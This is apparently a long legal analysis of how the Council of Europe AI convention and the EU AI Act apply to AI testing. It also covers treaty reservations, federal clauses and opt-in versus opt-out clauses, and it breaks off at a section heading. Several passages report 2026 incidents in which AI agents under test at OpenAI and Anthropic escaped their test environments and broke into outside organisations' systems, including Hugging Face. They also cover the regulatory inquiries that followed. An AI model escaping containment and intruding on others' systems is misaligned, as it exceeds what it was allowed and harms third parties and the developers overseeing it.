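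Whether the treaty applies to internal testing depends on how the test is set up. Tests that use invented data in a sealed computer environment are exempt. Tests that give the model open internet access, working passwords or real people's records have "the potential to interfere" with rights such as privacy, so the treaty applies even if nobody has been harmed. A harder case is a model that escapes from an environment its developer believed was sealed. The treaty's words "in such a way" refer to how the developer ran the test, and an escape is strong evidence that the method had that potential. The developer could reply that a regulator should not judge by hindsight, and the text does not settle whether an unforeseeable escape counts.

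The exemption is least certain for internal use by staff, because the treaty does not define "made available for use". On one reading, a model is available as soon as employees rely on it for their work. On another, it is available only when it is supplied to someone outside the company. The explanatory report's list of lifecycle stages treats supplying a system and making it available as a single step, which slightly favours the second reading. On either reading, the exemption covers only "research and development activities", so the treaty applies when a company uses its unreleased model to screen job applicants, which is not research on the model. If staff use the model to write code for its successor, the developer can describe all of that work as research, and the exemption probably holds on the second reading.

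Releasing a model ends the research exemption, because the model is then available for use. The state must have measures on transparency, remedies and risk management, and Article 16(2)(g) obliges it to require testing before first use where appropriate. That duty extends into the period when the model was still exempt. The state can meet it by making release conditional on tests, without regulating laboratory work that never leads to a release.

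### The AI Act's exclusions

The EU has said that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, which has research exclusions of its own. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, set them out for software developers:

- Article 2(6) excludes systems and models, including their output, that a provider has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
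- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

The Act also excludes military, defence and national security purposes outright, whereas the treaty leaves each party free to cover its security work.

The treaty brings research back within scope if the testing could interfere with rights, while the Act does so if the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A trial of a hiring system on real applicants meets both criteria. A simulated hacking exercise with a faulty barrier to the internet could meet the treaty's criterion, but it is not clearly a real-world test under the Act, because the developer planned a simulation.

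The Act is clearer than the treaty on internal use, at least for finished systems. Hermanns and colleagues explain that a provider puts a system into service by supplying it to a customer for first use or by using it itself in the EU for its intended purpose, so staff use can count. The rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, apply when a company places a model on the EU market. The definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

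### The Commission's 2026 inquiries

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, gained enforcement powers on 2 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used these powers within weeks of the incidents, to demand information from leading developers.

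Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

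*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

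Several lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The incidents happened before the models went on the EU market, and he thought it a stretch to say that an agent escaping during development had been "put into service". This argument fits the wording of Article 2(8) well. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less categorical. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports his view that the Act is product legislation and that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can act against an unreleased model.

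In September the Commission told Soares's publication, Tech Policy Press, that developers' duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. In October an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

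The official's position makes practical sense but has little support in the text. Article 2(8) depends on when and how testing takes place, not on the effects of an escape. The September statement is easier to defend for a model that later goes on sale, since its provider can then answer for the whole period, but harder to apply to a model that the developer never releases. This could matter for the inquiry, because OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes this finding and warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act.

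The Commission may have a better route. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Both companies already sell models in the EU and have continuing duties for them. If one of those models took part in a breach, its developer could not easily call the whole episode pre-market research. The Commission also seems to think some duties apply during testing. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on an earlier escape in May.

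Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs but that the AI Office lacks resources and political backing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a practical limit, because a provider can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggests regulators spell out what they may require, possibly including restrictions on internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems.

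If Scannell is right, the EU will have a gap in its law once the Framework Convention is in force. A test that could reach outside systems probably falls within the exception in Article 3(3), so the EU would owe the other parties some measure to address it, but the AI Act would impose nothing on the developer. The EU could rely on data protection or other law, as its declaration allows. The developer's duties, if any, would then depend on laws written for other purposes.

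### The reservation for federal states

The convention permits only one reservation. Under Articles 33 and 34, a federal state may accept only obligations consistent with the principles that govern relations between its central government and its constituent states. It must make the reservation when it signs or ratifies, and the convention must still apply to its central government. Article 34 offers this option to "any State", so the EU cannot use it.

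Where a matter falls under the constituent states' jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate on it, the federal government need only inform their authorities of the treaty's provisions "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. It does not have to ensure that they do.

Without the reservation, a federal government could breach the treaty because of provinces it has no power to command, since a state is responsible for its provinces and cannot use its constitution as an excuse. The Council of Europe presents the clause as a way to let as many states as possible join, and cites similar clauses in earlier treaties, including the 1951 Refugee Convention and its own Convention on Cybercrime. The federal signatories include the United States, Canada and Switzerland.

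The clause could matter most in the United States, where states such as California write their own AI laws. If the United States ratified with the reservation, the convention would bind federal agencies. A California agency that used AI to decide benefit claims would also be a public authority under the convention, but the federal government could argue that it had accepted obligations for that agency only as far as the US constitution let it direct the state. California might impose duties on private developers stricter than any in the convention, but if its legislature later repealed them, the United States would not necessarily be in breach.

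Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks the United States is reaching the same AI protections as Europe through its courts and state laws. If she is right, Americans may gain much of the protection without any international promise to keep it. The reservation would also be awkward for an administration that opposed state AI laws, because Article 33(2) would oblige it to encourage states to act on some of the treaty's provisions.

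Washington could not leave everything to the states, because the explanatory report requires any variation in coverage to rest on the constitution or on other fundamental principles about the division of powers. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, which includes the sale of AI models across the country, so the lack of a general federal AI statute reflects political choice more than a lack of constitutional power. The reservation would therefore protect Washington better with respect to state agencies than frontier developers. However, the same passage also refers to "well-established domestic law and practice", and a government could argue that in practice the states have taken the lead on private-sector AI.

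Critics of such a clause can fairly object that a person's protection under the treaty would depend on which part of a country they live in. The reservation also makes it hard for other parties to know what the federal state has promised. Articles 33 and 34 do not require it to list the subjects it leaves to its constituent states, and those subjects may change as its courts reinterpret the constitution.

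## Reservations and the human rights treaties

The Framework Convention permits only the federal reservation. The main United Nations human rights treaties give governments much more freedom to make reservations, and governments have used it since the first of these treaties, the Genocide Convention of 1948. When the United States joined the convention against racial discrimination in 1994, it made a reservation limiting its duties over private conduct. That is the closest precedent for a state that joins an AI treaty but leaves its companies out.

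### How a reservation takes effect

Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty permits only specified reservations that do not include it, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under Article 23, the state must put the reservation in writing and send it to the other states entitled to join.

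Those states then respond individually under Article 20. A reservation that the treaty expressly authorises needs no acceptance, while some treaties among small groups of states require acceptance by all parties. Otherwise, each state may accept, object or stay silent. Silence counts as acceptance twelve months after the state receives notice, but a state that joins after that period may still object when it joins. Once one other state has accepted the reservation, the reserving state counts as having joined the treaty.

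When a state objects to a reservation, the treaty still enters into force between it and the reserving state unless the objecting state clearly refuses treaty relations. Article 21 then excludes the provisions that the reservation concerns, but only between those two states and only to the extent of the reservation.

Suppose four states join a treaty on AI accidents. Each must report serious accidents on its territory to the others within ten days and give them technical help on request. Kestria, the invented state from the earlier example, makes a reservation exempting it from reporting accidents at private companies, and the reservation is compatible with the treaty. Ardmere says nothing for a year. Bellona objects. Corvane objects and refuses treaty relations with Kestria.

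| Pair | Reports on private companies | Reports on public bodies | Technical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestria and Ardmere | Neither owes them | Each owes them | Each owes it |
| Kestria and Bellona | Neither owes them | Each owes them | Each owes it |
| Kestria and Corvane | Neither owes them | Neither owes them | Neither owes it |
| Any two of Ardmere, Bellona and Corvane | Each owes them | Each owes them | Each owes it |

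Bellona, which objected, is in the same position as Ardmere, which stayed silent. Objection and silence have different effects when a reservation changes a duty instead of excluding it. If Kestria had claimed ninety days for its reports, that deadline would apply to both Kestria and Ardmere in their dealings with each other, while Kestria and Bellona would have no agreed deadline. Corvane's refusal is a stronger protest, but Corvane loses Kestria's technical help and its reports on public bodies. Kestria can withdraw the reservation at any time without anyone's consent (Article 22).

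*Conditions in U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2016) describes how the United States joined the Genocide Convention on two conditions. The International Court of Justice would need specific US consent to hear any dispute involving the United States, and nothing in the convention would require action that the US constitution prohibits. Mexico objected but kept treaty relations with the United States. The Netherlands also objected and does not regard the United States as a party.

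### Where the object-and-purpose test came from

Until 1951 the United Nations Secretary-General, who keeps the records of many treaties, generally followed the League of Nations practice of letting a state join with a reservation only if every party accepted it. The Genocide Convention has no article on reservations. Several states, including the Soviet Union, made reservations to Article IX, which sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, and other states objected. In November 1950 the General Assembly asked the court whether the reserving states could be parties.

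In its *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the International Court of Justice held by seven votes to five that a state could be a party despite objections to its reservation if the reservation was compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The majority reasoned that the General Assembly had wanted as many states as possible to join, and that excluding a state over a minor reservation would weaken the convention's authority. But it also reasoned that the drafters could not have meant to sacrifice the convention's purpose to gain members. The majority added that states had no interests of their own in such a treaty, only a common interest in its purpose.

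Four of the dissenting judges defended the unanimity rule in a joint opinion. They objected that under the majority's test, states would disagree about what was essential to a treaty, so nobody could be certain who its parties were. The International Law Commission also considered the test too subjective at first, but later adopted it in its draft of the Vienna Convention. The dissenters were partly right, because the United States has been a party to the Genocide Convention in its relations with Mexico but not with the Netherlands.

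The court has since held that a reservation to Article IX is compatible with the Genocide Convention, because it limits the court's jurisdiction and leaves the duties concerning genocide intact. It ruled this way on Rwanda's reservation in 2006. In 2025 it dismissed Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates because of a similar reservation, without ruling on whether genocide had occurred. The Dutch and Mexican view of the American reservation is hard to reconcile with these rulings. University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* discusses an argument that so many states had reserved against Article IX that it became optional in effect, and treats the point as unsettled.

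### The dispute over invalid reservations

The Vienna Convention forbids incompatible reservations but does not specify what happens when a state makes one anyway. Linderfalk describes one approach in which the state never became a party, and another in which the reservation is severed and the state is bound by the whole treaty. Some lawyers take a third view, that compatibility is a matter for the other states, which can accept any reservation they like.

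The European Court of Human Rights severed an invalid reservation in *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988). A police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for joining an unauthorised demonstration, and no court could fully review the board's findings of fact. Switzerland relied on an "interpretative declaration" that narrowed the right to a fair hearing. The court treated this as a reservation, found it too general to be valid under the European Convention on Human Rights, and held Switzerland to the full right. Switzerland had made this easier by accepting that it was a party to the Convention whether or not its declaration was valid.

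The court went further in *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995). Turkish forces had kept Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, from her land in northern Cyprus. Turkey had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for events on Turkish territory. The court struck out that limit and kept the acceptance, although Turkey insisted that its acceptance depended on the limit. It reasoned that Turkey must have known such limits were of doubtful validity when it made them.

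The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, tried to extend this approach beyond Europe. Its *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994) counted 150 reservations by 46 of the covenant's 127 parties. The committee argued that human rights treaties give rights to individuals and "are not a web of inter-State exchanges of mutual obligations". Governments therefore often have no reason to object, and their silence shows little about whether a reservation is valid. The committee concluded that it had to judge compatibility itself, and that an unacceptable reservation would generally be severable.

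Three governments replied in 1995:

- The United States denied that the committee could make binding rulings. It regarded its reservations as inseparable from its consent, so that if they were ineffective its ratification might be too.
- The United Kingdom accepted that the committee could express a view, but held that a state with a truly incompatible reservation had not become a party.
- France took a similar position, arguing that the decision belonged to the parties and that an invalid reservation made the state's consent invalid.

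This position would expel a state for an invalid reservation, but in practice it protects the reserving state, because few governments want to conclude that the United States has left the covenant. Bradley and Goldsmith (2000) defend it on principle in *Treaties, Human Rights, and Conditional Consent*. They argue that holding the United States to a treaty without the conditions it attached contradicts the rule that treaties bind states only by consent. The weakness of this argument is that the state also consented to a system that forbids incompatible reservations.

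The International Law Commission's 2011 *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* adopts a compromise. An invalid reservation has no legal effect, regardless of how other states responded to it. The reserving state is presumed to be bound without the reservation, unless it has expressed a different intention or one is otherwise established. The state may announce at any time that it does not intend to be bound on those terms, but if the treaty's monitoring body has found the reservation invalid, the state should make any such announcement within twelve months.

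The guide does not bind states, and a government can rebut the presumption, but only by saying openly that it prefers leaving to giving up its reservation. Some governments would rather leave, as Trinidad and Tobago did. Its reservation barred prisoners on death row from using the covenant's optional complaint procedure. The Human Rights Committee set the reservation aside in 1999, and the government left the procedure the next year. Severance therefore works best on states that value their membership more than the reservation, as Switzerland and Turkey apparently did.

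### Reservations to the women's rights convention

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), adopted in 1979, had 189 parties in October 2025, according to United Nations figures cited in *Reservations to International Human Rights Treaties* (Augustauskaitė-Keršienė, 2026). In August 2026, Overheid.nl's *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* listed 65 parties with a reservation or declaration, about a third of the total. Other states had objected to the reservations or declarations of 30 of these parties.

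These figures cover very different cases. Austria is on the list although it withdrew the last of its reservations in 2015. Argentina rejects only the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, as CEDAW allows. Bahrain will carry out Article 2, the general duty to eliminate discrimination, only within the bounds of Islamic law. It has similar or wider reservations on the nationality of children, women's choice of residence, and marriage.

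Augustauskaitė-Keršienė finds that states have reserved most often against Article 2 of CEDAW and Article 16, which requires equality in marriage and family life. CEDAW's expert committee considers these articles the core of the treaty and reservations to them impermissible. Not all reserving states invoke religion. India cites its policy of not interfering in communities' personal affairs, and Australia has not withdrawn its 1983 reservation on paid maternity leave.

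Article 2 requires measures against discrimination "by any person, organization or enterprise", so a state that makes the whole article subject to its own law also limits its promise to regulate employers, banks and landlords.

Algeria joined CEDAW in 1996 with reservations that made several provisions subject to its family code. Six European states objected in 1997 and 1998. The Dutch and Norwegian governments considered some of the reservations contrary to CEDAW's object and purpose, but said their objections did not prevent the treaty from entering into force between them and Algeria. Augustauskaitė-Keršienė reports that objecting states usually keep treaty relations in this way while asking the other government to reconsider, and asks what purpose such objections serve. Some objecting states also declare that the reserving state cannot benefit from its reservation, which amounts to severance,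 a stronger claim than an ordinary objection.

In November 2025 Algeria withdrew its CEDAW reservation on women's choice of residence, more than 27 years after the last of the six objections to it. The objections may have helped, but the delay makes it hard to credit them with much. The United States is not on the list of reserving parties because it signed CEDAW in 1980 but never ratified it, so it has fewer obligations to the other parties than Bahrain, which joined with reservations.

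### The American package for the civil and political rights covenant

The United States usually joins human rights treaties with conditions known as reservations, understandings and declarations (RUDs). Bradley and Goldsmith trace the practice to the 1950s, when senators feared that human rights treaties would override state laws and shift power to the federal government. To help defeat a constitutional amendment limiting the effect of treaties, the Eisenhower administration promised not to join any more human rights treaties. The amendment failed in the Senate by one vote. President Carter submitted several human rights treaties to the Senate in the late 1970s with proposed RUDs, and the United States ratified four human rights treaties on such terms between 1988 and 1994.

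The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 with five reservations, five understandings and four declarations. It reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before the age of 18. It accepted the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only as far as its own constitution already prohibited such treatment, and it rejected any restriction on constitutionally protected speech. One understanding was that state and local governments might carry out some of the provisions.

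One of the declarations stated that the covenant's substantive provisions were "not self-executing", meaning that American courts could not apply them without a further statute. The Senate and successive administrations gave four main reasons for this. They believed that US law already met the obligations that remained after the reservations, and they feared that slightly different wording in the treaty would unsettle existing rights. They also wanted to avoid lawsuits over which provisions courts could apply, and they thought that any change in domestic rights should pass through both houses of Congress.

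Nevada's courts considered the package in the case of Michael Domingues, whom the state had sentenced to death for two murders he committed at 16. Domingues argued that the covenant forbade the sentence and that the American conditions were invalid. A majority of the Nevada Supreme Court rejected the argument, though two justices took it seriously, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The US Supreme Court ended the death penalty for juvenile offenders in 2005, basing its decision on the US constitution.

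Unlike a reservation, a "not self-executing" declaration leaves the country's promise to other states intact but prevents people from enforcing it in American courts. In the four-link test, reservations limit the second link, what the United States has accepted, and the declaration leaves the fourth link to Congress.

Critics such as the legal scholar Louis Henkin believed the conditions threatened decades of work on international human rights law. If the reservations remove whatever exceeds US law and the declaration keeps the rest out of court, ratification changes nothing at home. Bradley and Goldsmith reply that without the conditions the United States would have stayed outside the treaties, as it had for decades. The history they recount supports this. Ratification also obliged the United States to report to the Human Rights Committee, which has repeatedly criticised the US conditions.

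### The American reservation on private conduct

The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, adopted in 1965, covers private conduct directly. Article 2(1)(d) requires each party to prohibit and end racial discrimination "by any persons, group or organization". Article 5 requires equality in rights that include work, housing and access to hotels, restaurants and transport. A state that joins without conditions must therefore regulate its companies on these matters.

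The United States ratified the convention in 1994 with three reservations, on freedom of speech, private conduct and the settlement of disputes (Herndon 2014). It added an understanding on federalism and a declaration that the convention was not self-executing. Bradley and Goldsmith read the reservation on private conduct as making clear that the country was not agreeing to change the traditional distinction between public and private in its civil rights law.

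The convention defines racial discrimination by reference to fields of "public life". In its reservation (United Nations Treaty Series, 1994), the United States interprets this as separating conduct that governments customarily regulate from private conduct that they do not. If the convention calls for "a broader regulation of private conduct", the United States accepts no obligation to legislate or take other measures under the listed provisions "except as mandated by the Constitution and laws of the United States".

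The reservation does not exempt companies as such, since governments customarily regulate hotels, employers and landlords. When the United States ratified the convention, federal law had banned racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants for thirty years. The reservation covers conduct that governments do not customarily regulate, where the United States must do only what its own law already requires. For example, the 1964 Civil Rights Act exempts genuinely private clubs from its rules on public accommodation. If the convention requires governments to act against a club that excludes members by race, the reservation probably releases the United States from that duty.

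If Congress repealed its ban on discrimination in hotels, the United States would be in breach on a narrow reading of the reservation, because hotels are part of the sphere that governments customarily regulate. On a broad reading, the closing words limit every duty over private conduct to what US law currently requires, so repeal would also remove the duty. The phrase "to the extent" favours the narrow reading. The government could still argue that customs change, and the text does not fix a date for judging them.

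The choice between these readings would matter much more for AI. If the United States joined a treaty on the safety of frontier models with the same reservation, the exclusion would cover most of what the treaty required of private developers, because there is no settled custom of regulating how they train and test such models. The fallback on US law would add little without a general federal AI statute, whereas in 1994 the same words left a large body of civil rights law in place. The EU's declaration on private actors also refers to domestic law, but as the means of applying the treaty, while the American reservation uses it to limit the duty.

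Under an unusual rule in Article 20 of the racial discrimination convention, a reservation counts as incompatible if two-thirds of the parties object. The United Nations' *International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination* has 182 parties, so 122 would have to object. The rule gives a clear answer in theory, but far fewer governments usually object. In the 2006 case on Rwanda, the International Court of Justice upheld Rwanda's reservation to the clause giving the Court jurisdiction over disputes, partly because no such majority had objected.

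In 2008 the convention's expert committee recommended that the United States consider withdrawing or narrowing its reservation to Article 2 and broadening its protection against discrimination by private individuals and organisations. The reservation remains in force.

American negotiators sought a similar result in the Framework Convention through an optional declaration. For a government that wants to limit its duties over companies, an option written into the treaty is safer than a reservation, because other states can object to a reservation and a monitoring body can call it invalid. Neither can easily challenge a state for using an option the treaty offers.

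### Who makes reservations

Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, found that liberal democracies attach more reservations, understandings and declarations to the main UN human rights treaties than other states do. Neumayer argues that governments that take a treaty seriously have more reason to check it against their own law, while those that plan to ignore it can ratify it without qualification.

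The covenant's record gives this some support. The CCPR Centre's *List of ICCPR reservations*, drawn from the UN treaty collection, includes seven states with a reservation or declaration on Article 21, the right of peaceful assembly: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, India, Monaco and Trinidad and Tobago. None is an obvious example of a government that fears all public protest. But a raw count treats a narrow statement on assembly the same as Bahrain's reservation to all of CEDAW's Article 2, so it is a better measure of how often states make reservations than of how much of their obligations they exclude.

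*Avoiding Obligation* (Hill, 2016) treats reservations as a way for governments to escape obligations that could constrain them at home, especially through domestic courts. *Reserving Rights* (Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky, 2020) compares the provisions of human rights treaties as well as the states that joined them, and finds that states reserve more often against provisions that impose strong, precise obligations and require domestic action. A clause requiring tests before a company may release a model would fit that description well, so a treaty that included one and allowed reservations would probably attract many.

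Buys studied 380 multilateral treaties that the United States joined between 1960 and 2009. The Senate's use of conditions grew significantly in the later decades, especially conditions other than reservations. Buys finds that the legal effect of understandings and declarations is often unclear, which makes a country's obligations harder to determine. Reservations, by contrast, have a settled definition and a procedure for responding to them.

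The effect of reservations on conduct is harder to measure than their frequency. A government usually reserves against a duty because its law already falls short, so poor performance afterwards does not show that the reservation caused it. A good study would need to compare similar states that faced the same duty with and without a reservation, which is difficult because states choose their reservations for reasons that also affect their conduct.

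### Whether objections have any force

Solaro's *The Problem of Reservations to Human Rights Treaties* starts from a mismatch between the Vienna Convention's rules, which assume that treaties regulate dealings between states, and human rights treaties, which protect individuals. The Dutch objection to Algeria's reservations is an example. If the treaty were an exchange of duties between states, the Netherlands could withhold from Algeria whatever Algeria withheld from it. But the Netherlands owes equal treatment to women under its own jurisdiction, and reducing their rights would neither help Algerian women nor put pressure on the Algerian government. Refusing treaty relations with Algeria would not help Algerian women either.

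The claim that objections have little legal force here is therefore largely correct. By objecting, a government still avoids having its silence count as approval, and it gives courts, monitoring bodies and local campaigners a public statement to cite. The ordinary rules also apply readily to the duties between states that some human rights treaty provisions create. The torture convention, for example, requires parties to help one another with criminal proceedings.

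AI treaties contain both kinds of duty. A duty to tell rejected loan applicants that an AI system assessed them is owed to people, so objecting to a reservation against it would have as little effect as the Dutch objection. A duty to share accident reports is an exchange between states. If Kestria stops reporting on its private companies, the other parties can stop reporting on theirs, though they might prefer not to, since withholding safety information could harm everyone.

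Duties to test or contain dangerous AI models only partly resemble human rights duties. A state owes them to people in other countries as well as its own residents, because an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in one country can break into computers in another. Other governments would therefore have a direct interest in objecting to a reservation, which they often lack when the reservation harms only the reserving state's residents. But they could not enforce the duty through reciprocity. Bellona cannot make its models safe for Ardmere and unsafe for Kestria, and if it stopped testing them in response to Kestria's reservation, it would endanger its own people first.

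## Opt-in and opt-out clauses, and how many states accept each

Negotiators can avoid the disputes that reservations cause by writing an opt-in or opt-out clause into the treaty. Both give a state the same freedom to choose. They differ only when the state does nothing, in which case only the opt-out clause binds it. The Framework Convention fits neither type, because it requires each party to choose and sets no default.

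To opt in or out, a state sends a letter to the body that keeps the treaty's records and gets any approval its own law requires. If governments decided only by weighing advantages and disadvantages, about as many should accept an obligation under an opt-in clause as under an opt-out clause.

### Acceptance of the International Court of Justice

Clauses on the International Court of Justice allow a test of that expectation. Many treaties let one party take another to the court over the treaty's meaning or application without asking for fresh consent. The commitment is much the same each time, but its form varies. Galbraith (2013), in *Treaty Options*, compared these forms across treaties that the UN Secretary-General keeps, and calculated the average share of parties that accepted the court's jurisdiction under each. The results, as van Aaken reports them in *Behavioral International Law and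 Economics* (2014), were:

| Form of the clause | Effect on a party that does nothing | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, with only an implied right to make a reservation | The court has jurisdiction | 95% |
| Compulsory, with an express right to opt out | The court has jurisdiction | 80% |
| Opt-in | The court has no jurisdiction | 5% |

The gap between 80% and 5% is the main finding. The gap between 95% and 80% is also interesting because states could lawfully refuse in both cases, yet four times as many did so when the treaty expressly mentioned that option.

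The choice between opt-in and opt-out clauses matters more each decade, because negotiators now almost always let states choose whether to be bound. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, examined 239 multilateral treaties concluded since 1945. Of these, 89 gave a party some way to bring another before the court, including through opt-in clauses. Only a handful prohibited reservations to the clause, and the latest dates from the early 1960s. Since the 1970s, almost every new clause has had an express opt-out or required an opt-in. All five clauses from the 2010s, including the one in the Paris Agreement on climate change, were opt-in.

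Sometimes very few parties accept an opt-in clause. When Vermeer and Akande wrote, four of the 34 parties to a 1998 protocol on heavy metal pollution had accepted the court's jurisdiction. Three of the 181 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention had accepted its opt-in clause for arbitration: Azerbaijan, Belgium and Vietnam. Vietnam usually opts out of the court's jurisdiction, so its acceptance of arbitration was a deliberate exception. No state had brought a case to the court under an opt-in clause in a treaty's main text.

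Opt-out clauses also produce more durable commitments. A state must normally opt out when it signs or joins. It can reverse that choice later, but a state that did not opt out at the start cannot do so afterwards without leaving the whole treaty.

In *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, Hyvarinen recommended Galbraith's article to the governments then drafting a new climate agreement. The article advises negotiators who want a robust treaty to use opt-out clauses or ordinary reservations, and to fall back on optional protocols if necessary. Only the Netherlands had opted in to the court's jurisdiction under the existing climate convention, but the governments put another opt-in clause into the Paris Agreement.

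### Optional protocols and individual complaints

An optional protocol is also a form of opt-in, since a state that does nothing is not bound by it. But Galbraith found that states join optional protocols to human rights treaties at much higher rates than they accept opt-in clauses in the main text, even when the legal effect is the same.

The procedures for individual complaints to the expert committees of human rights treaties are the clearest example. The conventions against racial discrimination and torture offer the procedure through an opt-in clause. The covenant on civil and political rights and the conventions on women's, children's and disability rights offer it through an optional protocol. About two-thirds of the parties to the covenant have joined its complaint protocol, while only about a third of the parties to the racial discrimination convention have accepted the equivalent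 clause. The General Assembly adopted these two procedures within a year of each other, in 1965 and 1966, so a change in the political climate is unlikely to explain the difference.

Galbraith attributes the difference to salience, or how noticeable an option is. A protocol has its own title, signing ceremony and list of parties. Campaigners can ask a government why it has not ratified the protocol, and parliament can debate it as a treaty. A clause near the end of a long convention attracts no such attention. This explanation is plausible, but it is as much political as psychological.

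The comparison also shows the limits of the 5% figure, since a third of parties is well below two-thirds but far above 5%. States apparently find it easier to accept a committee whose views on complaints are not binding than a court, and changing the form of the clause does not remove that difference.

A disadvantage of optional protocols is that a state can leave one while staying in the main treaty. The Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations each have an optional protocol that gives the court jurisdiction. By 2019 the protocols had 70 and 52 parties, against roughly 190 and 180 for the conventions. States had relied on them in nine applications to the court, several of them against the United States. The United States left the consular protocol after losing to Germany and Mexico over foreign prisoners on death row, and the diplomatic protocol in 2018 after Palestine sued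 over the American embassy in Jerusalem. It remained a party to both conventions. Vermeer and Akande conclude that a clause inside the main treaty is harder to escape, because a state must give up the rest of the treaty to be rid of it.

### The court's optional clause

States can also accept the court's jurisdiction in general. Article 36(2) of the court's Statute, the "optional clause", lets any party to the Statute (which includes every UN member) declare that it accepts jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. The clause was a compromise between small and middle powers, which wanted a court with compulsory jurisdiction over all states, and the great powers, which wanted to decide for themselves whether to accept its jurisdiction.

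| Year | States with a declaration in force | Share of eligible states |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 (predecessor court) | 42 of 49 | 86% |
| 1955 | 33 of 80 | 41% |
| 1979 | 45 of 155 | 29% |
| 1993 | 56 of 186 | 30% |
| 2009 | 67 of 192 | 35% |
| 2019 | 74 of 193 | 38% |

Iceland's declaration of February 2026 brought the total to 75, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*.

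These shares are much higher than 5%, although the clause is opt-in. One reason is that a state that makes a declaration can then sue every other state that has made one. Governments have also campaigned for declarations, as the Council of Europe did among its members. The court's reputation explains a good deal of the change over time. Vermeer and Akande link the low point of the 1970s partly to a 1966 ruling on South West Africa (now Namibia) that alienated newly independent states. They link the later recovery partly to the court's readiness to rule against the United States in the *Nicaragua* case.

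States have accepted less than the number of declarations suggests. Many declarations exclude whole classes of dispute, and most allow the state to withdraw or amend them at any time. France ended its declaration in 1974 after the court ordered interim measures over French nuclear tests, and the United States ended its own in 1985 after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case. Colombia withdrew in 2001 to try to keep a case by Nicaragua out of court. The right to withdraw on short notice makes an acceptance least reliable when a government most wants to avoid the court. Among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force.

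### The war crimes opt-out in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute (1998), which created the International Criminal Court, allows no reservations but contains one opt-out. Article 124 let a joining state declare that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals or on its territory. The drafters added this late in the negotiations, largely to satisfy France.

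Article 124 of the Rome Statute lets a state joining the International Criminal Court opt out, for seven years, of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. Of the more than 120 states that have joined, only France and Colombia used it. France withdrew its declaration in 2008, before the seven years had run, and Colombia's expired the following year. The member states voted in 2015 to delete the article, but the deletion takes effect only after seven-eighths of them ratify it.

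Inertia can explain part of this result, but embarrassment probably explains more, since few governments want to announce that they need protection from war crimes charges. The article also had an unusual feature that helped the court, which was that the exemption ended automatically after seven years, so a state that wanted to stay exempt could do so only by leaving the court.

### Do defaults cause the difference?

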